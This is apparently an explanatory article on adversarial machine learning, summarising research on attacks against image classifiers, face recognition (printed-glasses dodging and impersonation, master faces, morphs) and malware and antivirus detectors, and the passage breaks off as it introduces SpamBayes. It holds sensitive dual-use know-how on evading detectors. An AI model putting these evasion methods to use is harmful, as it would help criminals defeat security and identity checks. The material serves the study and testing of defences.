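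Mosbach and colleagues therefore tested several combinations on Tiny ImageNet, again with random targets and a budget of 16/255. Another released model had 31.8 per cent accuracy after ten attack steps, 10.0 per cent after 400 larger steps, and 3.6 per cent when the attack also used 100 random starting points. In networks trained on equal numbers of clean and altered images, pairing raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4 to 13.5 per cent. In networks trained only on altered images, it raised accuracy from 16.3 to 16.5 per cent, a much smaller gain than the one claimed in the original paper.

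### Why aiming at each label can find more errors

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends trying both targeted and untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack is easier in theory, but aiming at each wrong label in turn sometimes finds errors that a single untargeted search misses.

The two searches use different loss functions. Let p_y be the probability of the correct label y, and p_t the probability of the target label t. A common untargeted search raises −log p_y, which makes the correct label less probable. The corresponding targeted search lowers −log p_t, which makes the target more probable. In the untargeted search, the probability taken from the correct label may spread over many wrong labels, none of which becomes more probable than the correct one.

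Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the direction in which the untargeted search moves. If z_i is the logit of class i, and ∇z_i is the list of its derivatives with respect to the pixels, the direction is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Each wrong class influences the direction in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 90 per cent, A has 9 per cent and B has 1 per cent. The search then gives A nine times as much weight as B. If no change within the budget puts A in first place, but a different change would do so for B, the untargeted search may spend all its steps on A and fail. A search aimed at B would succeed.

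The direction can also disappear when p_y is almost 1, because p_y − 1 and all the other p_i are then almost 0, and the computer may round the whole expression to zero. For the targeted loss, the same calculation gives a direction close to ∇z_t − ∇z_y, which does not shrink as the network becomes more confident.

Croce and Hein found such a case among the CIFAR-10 models they tested. Nearly all the derivatives had vanished, and their untargeted search on −log p_y left the model with 79.67 per cent accuracy, hardly less than its 81.30 per cent without an attack. A search aimed at each wrong label reduced it to 41.16 per cent. That search used a loss of their own design:

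−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2).

Here z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The numerator is how far the target's logit is below the correct class's logit. Multiplying every logit by ten pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 but leaves the fraction unchanged, so larger logits alone cannot hide a network's errors.

### How AutoAttack combines the two

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which they proposed as a minimum test for any new defence:

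- an untargeted form of projected gradient descent that raises −log p_y and adjusts its own step size
- a targeted form that uses the new loss and aims at nine wrong labels in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error, also with nine targets
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and sees only the network's scores, for up to 5,000 queries.

The nine targets are the wrong labels with the highest scores on the unaltered image. They cover every wrong label in CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1 per cent of those in ImageNet. One reason for this design is that an untargeted version of FAB needs the derivatives of every class score at each step, which takes too much computation and memory with 1,000 classes. The targeted version compares the correct class with only one target at a time.

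AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if it withstands all four attacks. An attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, even one it wasn't searching for. AutoAttack therefore measures untargeted misclassification, although two of its four attacks search for chosen labels.

On an adversarially trained ImageNet model with a budget of 4/255, the untargeted search with the new loss reduced accuracy to 32.0 per cent, and the targeted search reduced it to 27.7 per cent. All four attacks together reduced it to 27.6 per cent, while the model's developers had reported 33.38 per cent. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted search was stronger on 35 of the 36 models, in one case by more than 12 percentage points. Part of this advantage may come from extra effort, since the targeted search had nine attempts per image and the untargeted search had five. On MNIST, however,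 the untargeted search was stronger on six of nine models despite having fewer attempts. These results support the advice to use both searches.

### Robust accuracy on ImageNet today

RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant models, tests them with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 30 ImageNet models in the ranking. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, their robust accuracy averaged 46.69 per cent, compared with 73.12 per cent on unaltered images. Even on unaltered images, they were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinarily trained networks of the same design.

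The strongest models do better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four of them on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, again with any wrong label counting as a successful attack and perturbations limited to 4/255. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, is the share of correctly classified images on which AutoAttack succeeded.

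| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 24% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 33% |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 41% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 27.9 per cent that Kannan and colleagues claimed, because the budget is only a quarter as large, which makes defence easier, and any wrong label now counts, which makes it harder. The table probably overstates the danger from the gun seller, who needs a label outside a whole group. AutoAttack steers images towards the labels that the network already ranks highest, and for a revolver these are likely to include other guns. A robust accuracy of 62.3 per cent doesn't show how many of the errors would be useful to him.

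In other respects the figures may be too favourable. AutoAttack cannot prove that it has found every error, and a better attack may find more. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 model at 75.28 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10 per cent under a stronger attack adapted to that model.

The figures also cover only small changes to existing photographs, whereas some attackers can make their own images. Reznik and colleagues assigned a different label to each of two robust networks, such as "lion" and "container ship", and searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture that each network would confidently classify as its assigned label. They produced 1,008 such images from pairs of the four networks in the table, and 60 people chose between the two labels for each image they saw. The majority's choice matched another person's about 86 per cent of the time, while each network matched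 people's choices only about half the time.

When two networks always disagree about a picture and people have to side with one of them, the networks must agree with people half the time on average. But people didn't consistently favour any one network, so the search could mislead each of the four. On the same images, 17 other robust models agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time.

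### Attacks prepared on another model

An attacker who can't inspect a network can prepare images on a different one, called a surrogate, and hope they also fool the first. Defenders can use the same method to test a defence. If images from a surrogate fool a defended network that resists direct attack, the defence has probably only made such images harder for a direct attack to find.

Adversarial images made for one model often fool another, but they seldom make it predict the label the attacker chose. In 2021, Ozbulak and colleagues described it as well known that targeted transfer succeeds far less often than untargeted transfer on ImageNet. They noted that many papers on new attacks therefore reported only untargeted transfer and did not examine which wrong labels the images received.

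They examined those labels for seven networks, from older designs such as AlexNet to two vision transformers, starting from 19,025 images that all seven labelled correctly. For each attack, they targeted a selected class on one network and tested the altered image on the others. The projected gradient descent budget was 38/255, large enough to produce many transfers. Among the images that fooled another network, 71 per cent received one of the five labels that this network had ranked highest for the original picture. The first of the five is the correct label, so four of the 999 wrong labels account for 71 per cent of the errors. The second and third choices alone account for almost 60 per cent.

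Most errors also stayed within the same group of classes:

| Group | Classes in the group | Errors within the group | Expected if errors were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 13% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 6% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 2% |

The last column is the group's share of the 999 wrong labels. These results suggest that moving an image away from its correct class transfers better than moving it towards a chosen one. The second network may no longer classify the altered picture of a collie as a collie, and instead output its own next-best label. That is enough for an attacker who only needs the wrong breed, but not for one who needs "container ship".

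An untargeted transfer rate can therefore make an attack seem more serious than it is. Suppose an attack fools the second network on 90 per cent of the images, and in 71 per cent of those errors the wrong label is one of the network's next-best guesses. Then only 26 per cent of all the images receive a more distant label.

Even when an attack aims at a chosen label on the surrogate, the reported result may not measure targeted transfer. Kannan and colleagues prepared images with random targets on one of their networks and tested them on an earlier defence. The defence's accuracy, which had been 66.6 per cent under previous transfer attacks, fell to 47.1 per cent. Accuracy measures how often the defended network gave the correct label, so we can't tell from it how often the network gave the attacker's chosen label.

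Untargeted transfer is still the usual test. *Season* (2026) uses what it describes as the standard setting, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, eight other networks as victims and a perturbation budget of 16/255. An image counts as a success if a victim misclassifies it.

Recent results for chosen labels are better than the early ones, but they depend heavily on the target, as with "bicycle" and "road" in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, and on how success is defined. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses ResNet-50 to guide an image generator, then tests the pictures on five other ImageNet classifiers. Its three methods achieved average success rates of 20.73, 27.57 and 30.08 per cent, counting a picture as a success if the target was among the classifier's five most probable labels. The rates would be lower if the target had to come first. They are also not comparable with those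 of attacks that must keep every pixel within 16/255 of a given photograph, because these methods generate new pictures.

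## Face recognition: avoiding a match and posing as someone else

In face recognition, the classes are people, and the systems do two jobs. Verification checks whether someone is the person they claim to be, as when a phone compares a face with its owner's. Identification looks for a face among enrolled people, whose reference images the system already holds, as when a camera compares passers-by with a watchlist. Most systems report a match only if a similarity score or a probability passes a threshold.

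A thief with a stolen phone has to match one particular person, its owner. A wanted man who walks past a watchlist camera has to avoid a match with his own entry. The international standard for testing defences against such people, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), calls the thief a biometric impostor and the wanted man a biometric concealer. It measures their success separately:

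| Task | Attacker | The attack succeeds if | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Impostor | the system accepts the claim | impostor attack presentation accept rate |
| Verification | Concealer | the system rejects the claim | concealer attack presentation reject rate |
| Identification | Impostor | the system returns the chosen person's name or, in some uses, any name | impostor attack presentation identification rate |
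| Identification | Concealer | the system doesn't return the attacker's name or, in some uses, returns no name | concealer attack presentation non-identification rate |

The second row may look odd, but a person whom someone forces to unlock a phone may want the phone to reject him.

The wanted man in the last row needs the system to return no name, because the police will still stop him if it matches him to another wanted man. Strictly speaking, "no name" is one chosen output, but it is easy to reach because a watchlist system returns it for nearly everyone who walks past.

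The two attackers also need different disguises. According to the English text of *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, 2024), the Czech edition of the standard, both disguises must look natural to any attack detector and pass the system's image quality checks. The impostor's disguise must also match the target's stored reference, while the concealer's should match no stored reference. Hiding the whole face, for example with a bag, works poorly at a border gate because a system that can't find usable features may require another attempt or alert staff.

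### Printed glasses for two purposes

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) tested both goals with printed spectacle frames in *Accessorize to a Crime*. They call avoiding recognition "dodging" and posing as a chosen person "impersonation". Their attacker knows the network's parameters but can't edit the camera's image, so she can only change her appearance. She also has to be inconspicuous, and glasses attract less attention than heavy make-up.

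In *Adversarial Generative Nets*, a 2018 follow-up, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues equated impersonation with targeted attacks and dodging with untargeted ones. Since the attacker always starts from her own face, impersonation is more precisely source/target misclassification, and dodging by one person is source misclassification. A dodging rate averaged over many attackers comes closer to measuring the untargeted goal.

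The 2016 experiments used three networks. Network A, which other researchers had built, recognises 2,622 celebrities. Sharif and colleagues made the other two by keeping most of A's layers and training a new final stage on about 40 images per person. Network B recognises ten people, five of them celebrities and five from the laboratory. Network C recognises 140 celebrities and three of the paper's authors. B and C labelled about 97 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. Both had to be trained to recognise the attackers, because a network can't correctly name someone it wasn't trained on, so that person would avoid a match without any disguise.

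Let L(x, c) be a loss that is low when the network assigns image x to person c and high when it does not, and let r be the change to the glasses. An attacker minimises L(x + r, t) to impersonate person t, while person s maximises L(x + r, s) to dodge recognition. These are the same two searches as on ImageNet. The search starts from frames of a single colour, such as yellow, and adjusts the colours step by step. Each step also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, so that the pattern still works if the glasses slip a little.

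Printed glasses have to work in many photographs, and both the printer and the camera distort colours. For impersonation, Sharif and colleagues therefore minimised

Σ L(x + r, t) + 0.15·TV(r) + 0.25·NPS(r),

where the sum runs over a set of photographs of the attacker. TV(r), the total variation, grows with the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera may not capture accurately. NPS(r), the non-printability score, is high for colours that the printer cannot reproduce. For dodging, −L(x + r, s) replaces the first loss. A full search of 300 steps took about 4.4 hours on a laptop, and printing a pair of frames cost 22 cents.

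### From edited images to a real camera

Sharif and colleagues first edited digital images. When the attacker could change the whole face, every attempt to avoid a match or pose as someone else succeeded against network A. But these edits changed each pixel by an average of 1.7, while printing and scanning a pattern changed each pixel by an average of 22.9, so the edits would probably not survive printing.

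When the changes were restricted to the glasses, about 6.5 per cent of the image, dodging still succeeded every time on all three networks. Impersonation succeeded every time on B and C but in 91.67 per cent of attempts on A. Sharif and colleagues suspect that, with 2,622 people in A, other people's classes may lie between the attacker and the target. The search would then have to cross several boundaries to impersonate the target, while dodging requires crossing only the first.

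For the physical test, the researchers Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer wore the printed glasses. They stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs. The researchers chose the impersonation targets at random.

| Attacker | Network | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
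|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | B | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| Sharif | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |
| Bhagavatula | B | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| Bhagavatula | C | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| Bauer | B | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| Bauer | C | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |

Across the six rows, the average success rate is 96 per cent for dodging and 68 per cent for impersonation, but no single row has an impersonation rate close to 68. Impersonation worked nearly every time for four targets and about one time in six for the other two. The target's sex and age don't explain the pattern, since Bauer, a 41-year-old man, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich far more often than Sharif, a 24-year-old man, passed as Clive Owen. Six pairs are too few to show what makes a target hard to impersonate.

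With the normal frames, which covered 6 per cent of the image, Sharif did not avoid recognition by network B in any photograph, so his results against B used larger frames covering 10 per cent. He was the only person in B's training data who wore glasses, and the paper conjectures that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

The last column shows the results when the system accepts a name only above a minimum probability, 0.85 for network B and 0.90 for network C. On B this threshold stopped every false acceptance of people who weren't trying to deceive the system, while the network still accepted 92.31 per cent of genuine images. Two of the six impersonations now always failed, but two others still always worked. Without the threshold, an impersonation that works one time in six may be enough to open a door that allows unlimited attempts. Three independent attempts would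 open it about 41 per cent of the time.

A threshold can make dodging easier but never harder. If the network gives the dodger's own name a probability of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.85, it doesn't recognise her, even though her name comes first. Raising the threshold to keep impostors out therefore makes it easier for dodgers to get past. The dodging rates in the table were measured without a threshold, and they include photographs that the network confidently assigned to someone else. Those results wouldn't help a dodger who needs the watchlist to return no name.

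### Attackers who can't see inside the system

Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service that returns only the three most likely names and their scores. They trained it to recognise the same ten people as network B. Randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge recognition in several images, so the researchers concentrated on impersonation.

The search started with 25 random patterns for the glasses and repeatedly moved each one towards the best patterns found so far. If the target isn't among the top three names, the attacker can't tell whether a change has helped. The search therefore first impersonated someone who was among them, because the real target might then appear later. The attack succeeded in three runs for each of the four pairs of attacker and target, and the average for a pair ranged from 25 to 134 queries. The service's limit of 50,000 free queries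 a month would not have stopped it. The attack used edited images, and nobody wore the glasses in front of a camera.

Someone avoiding recognition can also attack the detector, which finds faces before the system tries to name them. Changes to the face alone hid the faces in 19 of 20 photographs from Viola-Jones, then the most popular detector, but the changes were large enough to notice. Adding accessories such as a blond wig and a winter hat hid all 20 with smaller changes. This, too, was a purely digital test. Evading the detector suits the wanted man better than dodging does, because the system doesn't return a name unless it finds a face.

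These networks date from 2016. *FACESEC*, a later testing framework, classifies attacks by the attacker's goal (dodging or impersonation), the kind of change, the attacker's knowledge, and whether the change has to work on one image or many. In its tests of five systems, an attacker without full access gained much more from knowing a network's architecture than from knowing its training data.

### Detecting the disguise

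Sharif and colleagues asked which name the system would output. A second defence, presentation attack detection, is meant to catch people who hold up a photograph or wear a mask. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports a test of 82 such algorithms from 45 developers at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. All 82 had a function for detecting impersonation, and 27 also had one for detecting evasion, NIST's term for concealment.

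The test used about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 ordinary ones. Ngan and colleagues set each algorithm's threshold so that it raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of the ordinary images, then counted the attacks it missed. They used five types of attack for the impersonation test and nine for the evasion test. The five types common to both gave these results, with photographs counted a second time in close-up:

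| Attack | Lowest miss rate, impersonation | Lowest miss rate, evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph on paper or a screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, with hands and edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 7% | 13% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 13% | 62% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 1.2% | 14% |

NIST named only the attack types that several developers could detect well. Among the attacks used only for evasion, the best algorithms detected every protective face mask but missed 12 per cent of the undisclosed type 2 attacks.

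Part of the difference between the columns arises because the best of 82 algorithms will usually beat the best of 27. But individual algorithms show the gap too. One from the company Cyberlink missed 1 per cent of the silicone masks when checking for impersonation and 60 per cent when checking for evasion. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that developers tuned the two functions to different attacks. Evasion detection also has to cover more kinds of attack, because any covering that hides a face may help someone avoid a match.

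The size of the gap depends on the threshold. When the same Cyberlink algorithm is set to miss no more than 1 per cent of the silicone masks, it raises false alarms on 0.7 per cent of ordinary images in the impersonation test and 4.1 per cent in the evasion test. A bank may accept extra false alarms to keep fraudsters out, but at an airport gate with 10,000 honest travellers a day, even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would stop 100 of them.

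An impostor's mask has to pass the detector and also match the target, so if 13 per cent of masks pass and half of those match, the impostor succeeds 6.5 per cent of the time. Someone concealing their identity also has to pass the detector, but then only has to avoid a match, which was usually easier in the glasses experiment. The same detector miss rate may therefore lead to more successful concealments than impersonations.

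An average over attack types can also mislead. The ISO/IEC standard compares two detectors on ten types of attack. The first catches nine types every time and the tenth never, for an average of 90 per cent, while the second catches 85 per cent of attacks of each type. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type can defeat it every time.

Ngan and colleagues tested only software that examines a finished image or video. They left out extra sensors, systems that ask the user to blink or turn their head, and injection attacks, in which the attacker feeds a digital image into the system, bypassing the camera. *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, April 2025) describes a new round planned for the second half of 2025, with new data and attention to false alarms. The US Department of Homeland Security runs a separate series of tests. According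 to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*, the series began with matching selfies to identity documents, moved on to checking the documents themselves, and then turned to presentation attacks.

### Any member of a useful set

Many attackers don't need to pass as one particular person. Suppose an office's face recognition system has 1,001 people enrolled, 20 of whom are allowed into the laboratory. An employee who isn't one of the 20 wears glasses that make the system identify him as someone else. If these errors are spread evenly over the other 1,000 people, the system identifies him as the laboratory's director 0.1 per cent of the time, and as one of the 20 authorised people 2 per cent of the time.

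The employee's set of winning outputs, W(s), contains 20 names, so his goal is wider than impersonating the director and much narrower than dodging. Like the gun seller, who needs any label except a weapon, he can succeed with more than one output. This goal can be called "any member of a useful set".

In practice the errors aren't spread evenly. Some people resemble each other, and some names are wrongly assigned more often than others, as Sharif's was to people in glasses. Grother reports that even in the best NIST results for identification, some pairs of different people score as high as two images of the same person, and he suggests that they may be twins. Suppose ten of the 1,000 people look like the employee and their names account for half of his misidentifications, while the other 990 share the rest evenly. His chance of receiving an authorised name then rises from 2 to about 11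 per cent if two of the ten may enter the laboratory, and falls to 1 per cent if none of them may.

These percentages apply to an attacker who accepts whatever name the classifier outputs. An attacker who can search for a pattern will try all 20 names and keep the easiest, so a few hard targets like Colin Powell offer little protection. A test that randomly draws one target per attacker would therefore underestimate the risk to the laboratory.

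The attacker may not even know who the 20 are. A master face is an artificial face designed to match as many enrolled people as possible. *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* uses the term "wolf artefacts" for objects that help an impostor pass as any enrolled person. Knowing some of the stored references makes such an object easier to build. An attacker without them can experiment on a similar system, using faces from the general population instead. According to the standard, a synthetic sample with abnormal features might also match a wide range of people, and evaluators who test such samples must report how much they raise the impostor's accept rate.

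Suppose a master face matches 5 per cent of people. It has a 5 per cent chance of unlocking a stolen phone with one owner. At the laboratory door, where a match with any of 20 people is enough, its chance of success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, if the matches are independent. Also trying a second master face that matches a different 5 per cent of people would raise the chance of unlocking the phone to 10 per cent.

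Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure this risk. Grother compares algorithms at a threshold where only one in a million comparisons between different people produces a match. At that threshold, an ordinary stranger has about a 20 in a million chance of matching one of the 20 authorised people. That rate is an average over people who aren't trying to deceive the system, whereas an attacker would look for the rare face that matches far more people than average.

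### Forged documents and blended faces

Many companies now verify customers remotely by comparing a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Biometric Update's *Entries open for IJCB 2026 competition on ID card and passport forgery* reports a growing number of attacks in which someone uses a fake document to impersonate another person. The attacker needs the system to accept a chosen identity. The claim of growth is a trade publication's general statement, which is weaker evidence than a measured rate.

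A forger can pass a check that compares a selfie with an identity document without fooling the face matcher. If he puts his own photograph on a document with the victim's name, the selfie and the document show the same person. The matcher is correct to report a match, and only a check of the document can expose the fraud. If the document carries the victim's photograph, the forger needs a false match with that face, as in impersonation with glasses.

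Researchers are also training detectors on a wider range of attacks, including the digital ones that NIST left out. The *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) simulated 54 types of attack, 40 of them digital, on each of 2,875 participants, and 137 teams competed. The competition compared research entries, so its results don't measure how often attackers defeat systems in use.

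A morph, an image that blends two people's faces, changes the stored reference instead of the face at the camera. If a passport carries a morph of its owner and an accomplice, both may match it. If the accomplice is a wanted man and travels on that passport, he is both an impostor and a concealer. The morph helps him match the passport but doesn't change his own face, so a watchlist camera at the same airport may still recognise him. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, with results updated in January 2026, measures how many morphs a detector misses when it is allowed to wrongly flag only 0.3 per cent of ordinary photographs.

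## Malware and spam filters: missed threats and false alarms

A malware detector sorts programs into malicious and benign, and a spam filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, so an attacker's only choice is whether to cause a missed threat or a false alarm. The two errors are linked because most of these systems compute a score and flag everything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more malware but also blocks more legitimate programs.

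### Malware that passes as benign

Defenders usually test whether malware can pass as benign, because a single missed program may be enough to encrypt a company's files or steal its passwords. Papers use different names for this goal here too. *MAB-Malware* (2020) calls it untargeted, because its detector doesn't distinguish between kinds of malware. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Kozák and Jureček, 2025) calls it targeted, in the older sense that the attacker has chosen victims.

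A malware author can change as much of a file as he likes, whereas someone who alters a photograph usually has to keep the change small. But the malware must still run and do its damage. According to *MAB-Malware*, even a small change that fools the detector counts as a failure if it stops the malware from working.

The attacker therefore has a set V(m) instead of a perturbation budget. This set contains every variant of the program m that keeps its malicious function. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a detector may label every variant in V(m) as malicious. If it does, no attack on that program can succeed. For most programs, though, V(m) is far too large for a defender to check, since a programmer can rename parts of the code, encrypt its text or add instructions that never run.

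An attack on a malware detector has to evade detection and keep the malware working, and *PhantomCall* (2026) measures these separately. Its attack success rate counts only evasion, and its semantics preservation rate is the share of evading variants that still behave like the original. If the attack succeeds on 80 per cent of programs but only half of the successful variants still work, the attacker has usable malware in 40 per cent of cases.

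### A test with working Android malware

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier studies and found that many checked only that an altered Android app could be installed and opened. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app may open normally even if the alteration has disabled its harmful part.

Scano and colleagues attacked four detectors that examine an app without running it. One of them, Drebin, records which features an app has, such as a web address, permission to send text messages or a call to a particular Android function. An attacker can hide suspicious features by encrypting web addresses or calling functions indirectly, and can add features common in benign apps, such as extra permissions and code that never runs.

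One change may affect several features. In an example from the paper, hiding a suspicious feature forces the attacker to add another one, which cancels the gain. With full knowledge of the detector, the attacker can account for this with a table E that has a row for each feature and a column for each possible change. An entry is −1 if the change removes the feature, +1 if it adds it and 0 if it does neither. If the detector adds up a weight for each feature, and w is the list of weights, wᵀE gives how much each change would raise or lower the malware score. The attacker chooses the changes that lower it most.

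This attack evaded Drebin every time by changing an average of one feature. It also always evaded SecSVM, a version of Drebin designed to resist such attacks, but had to change 6.2 features on average.

A black-box attacker sees only the detector's score. He uses up to six queries to find out which types of change matter, then repeatedly combines and randomly alters sets of changes, looking for a lower score. Scano and colleagues allowed 40 queries and 300 changes per app. They tested this attack on 100 correctly detected malicious apps from each of two collections, one with test apps from 2018 and the other from 2020 to 2022. For comparison, they also ran AdvDroidZero, an earlier attack that copies blocks of code from benign apps.

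To check whether the malware still worked, the researchers ran original and altered apps on a real phone for four minutes each, exploring the buttons and menus in the same way. An altered app passed if it didn't crash and used all the monitored Android functions that the original had used. Of the 50 apps checked for each attack, 46 passed with the new attack and 28 with AdvDroidZero.

| Test apps | Detector | New attack: evaded | New attack: evaded and working | AdvDroidZero: evaded | AdvDroidZero: evaded and working |
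|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Drebin | 94% | 86% | 84% | 48% |
| 2018 | SecSVM | 96% | 88% | 89% | 51% |
| 2018 | APIGraph | 95% | 87% | 70% | 40% |
| 2018 | MaMaDroid | 100% | 92% | 93% | 53% |
| 2020–2022 | Drebin | 96% | 88% | 31% | 18% |
| 2020–2022 | SecSVM | 95% | 87% | 33% | 19% |
| 2020–2022 | APIGraph | 85% | 78% | 30% | 17% |

The "evaded and working" figures are estimates. Scano and colleagues multiplied each evasion rate by the attack's average pass rate, which assumes that broken apps evade detection as often as working ones. This may overstate the figure for AdvDroidZero, which altered thousands of components per app on average, compared with about 330 for the new attack. The apps with the most copied code may be both the most likely to evade detection and the most likely to break. A four-minute run also can't show whether malware that waits a week before acting still works.

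Still, the weaker check, a basic installation test, can pass many apps that no longer work. Scano and colleagues also examined 100 apps published with another earlier attack, ADE. All 100 passed it, but only 8 of the 50 they ran still worked properly.

They then tried their attack on VirusTotal, a website that runs about 70 commercial scanners on each uploaded file. With ten queries per app, the average share of scanners that flagged the malware fell from 27 to 13 per cent. Signing the unaltered apps with a new certificate, which changes the file's digital fingerprint, was enough on its own to lower the share to 22 per cent. At 13 per cent, about nine scanners on average still detect each app. The attack can still succeed if the victim uses one of the other scanners, but an app store that rejects anything flagged by a single scanner would block the app.

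### When the detector names a family

Some detectors also name the malware's family, a group of closely related programs. A model with ten families and a benign class has 110 possible pairs of source and target. Ten of them lead from a family to "benign", ten lead from "benign" to a family, and the other 90 lead from one family to another. An attacker may want one of those 90, such as having ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim pays, labeled as adware, which only displays advertisements, because a busy security team may not deal with adware until the next day.

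*Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (2018) applies the same untargeted and targeted searches to malware as to photographs, but requires the malware to keep working. If the model sorts malware into families, an untargeted attack may succeed only in changing the predicted family, and an antivirus program would still block the file. As with the gun seller on ImageNet, a tester has to count the labels that help the attacker.

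The attacker may also care about only one malware family, usually his own. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) published 44,347 altered Windows programs labelled by family, 98.35 per cent of which evaded EMBER, a standard classifier. Testers can use the labels to calculate an evasion rate for each family, much as they can calculate robust accuracy for each class of photograph.

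### Legitimate software flagged as malware

An antivirus program that mistakes legitimate software for malware may delete it or quarantine it so that it can't run. If the software is a driver or part of the operating system, the computer may stop working properly. The software's maker may lose sales, and users may lose trust in the antivirus program.

Kozák and Jureček reversed seven malware evasion attacks so that they cause false alarms on benign Windows programs. The reversed attacks run until the detector flags the program, rather than until it stops flagging it. Attacks that follow the detector's derivatives move in the opposite direction, and attacks that insert pieces of benign software insert pieces of malware instead. Kozák and Jureček tested both the original and reversed attacks against MalConv, a neural network, and GBDT, a set of decision trees.

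| What the attack changes | Detector | Benign flagged as malicious | Malicious passed as benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the MS-DOS header | MalConv | 71.9% | 93.1% |
| The header and the short MS-DOS program after it | MalConv | 97.6% | 56.0% |
| The same, plus the space up to the next header | MalConv | 96.8% | 43.5% |
| Bytes in unused space | MalConv | 31.0% | 42.2% |
| Inserted content from the opposite class | MalConv | 16.3% | 36.3% |
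| A series of changes, with unnecessary ones removed | MalConv | 65.0% | 91.0% |
| A series of changes, with unnecessary ones removed | GBDT | 84.1% | 74.8% |
| A random series of changes | GBDT | 30.3% | 36.1% |

Neither making malware look benign nor making benign programs look malicious is consistently easier. Even among the three attacks that change the MS-DOS header, one works better on malware and two work better on benign programs. This header is at the start of every Windows program for compatibility with an older operating system, so an attacker can change most of it without affecting the program.

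However, the two columns don't represent equal harm. A malware author controls the program he wants to get past the detector, so he can alter it and distribute the altered copy. Someone who wants to harm a software company has to get the company's program blocked, but a scanner that flags an altered copy may still accept the original. So the attacker must either tamper with the program before the company distributes it or change the detector so that it flags the original.

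In the documented cases, unidentified attackers changed what detectors flagged by altering copies of legitimate files. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's director of antimalware research, told Reuters that in March 2013 many customers complained that Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined printer code. After about six hours, he found that someone had inserted bad code into a legitimate file. Microsoft had ruled the altered copy malicious, and its program then quarantined the original because the two looked so similar. Over the following months, Batchelder's team found thousands of legitimate files altered to look malicious. The antivirus company Avast found altered network drivers, and its competitor AVG received waves of altered files about four times a year for roughly four years.

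In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had accused it of secretly tricking competitors, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging harmless files. Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign and said it had been the victim of a similar attack in November 2012. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. The incidents are better supported than the allegation because named executives described them.

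Kaspersky had openly run a related experiment, in which it created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous. Boris Sharov, head of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory, describing them as clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them at first, and half of the products did a week later.

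Both companies concluded that many competitors copied other companies' verdicts. An attacker who gets one trusted scanner to flag a file may therefore not need to fool the others. Security executives told Reuters that by 2015 false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies relied less on each other's verdicts.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

Nobody outside the antivirus companies can see exactly how those files changed the detectors. Such an attack is easier to follow on a simpler system. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The experiment is old, and its percentages are a poor guide to current email services.

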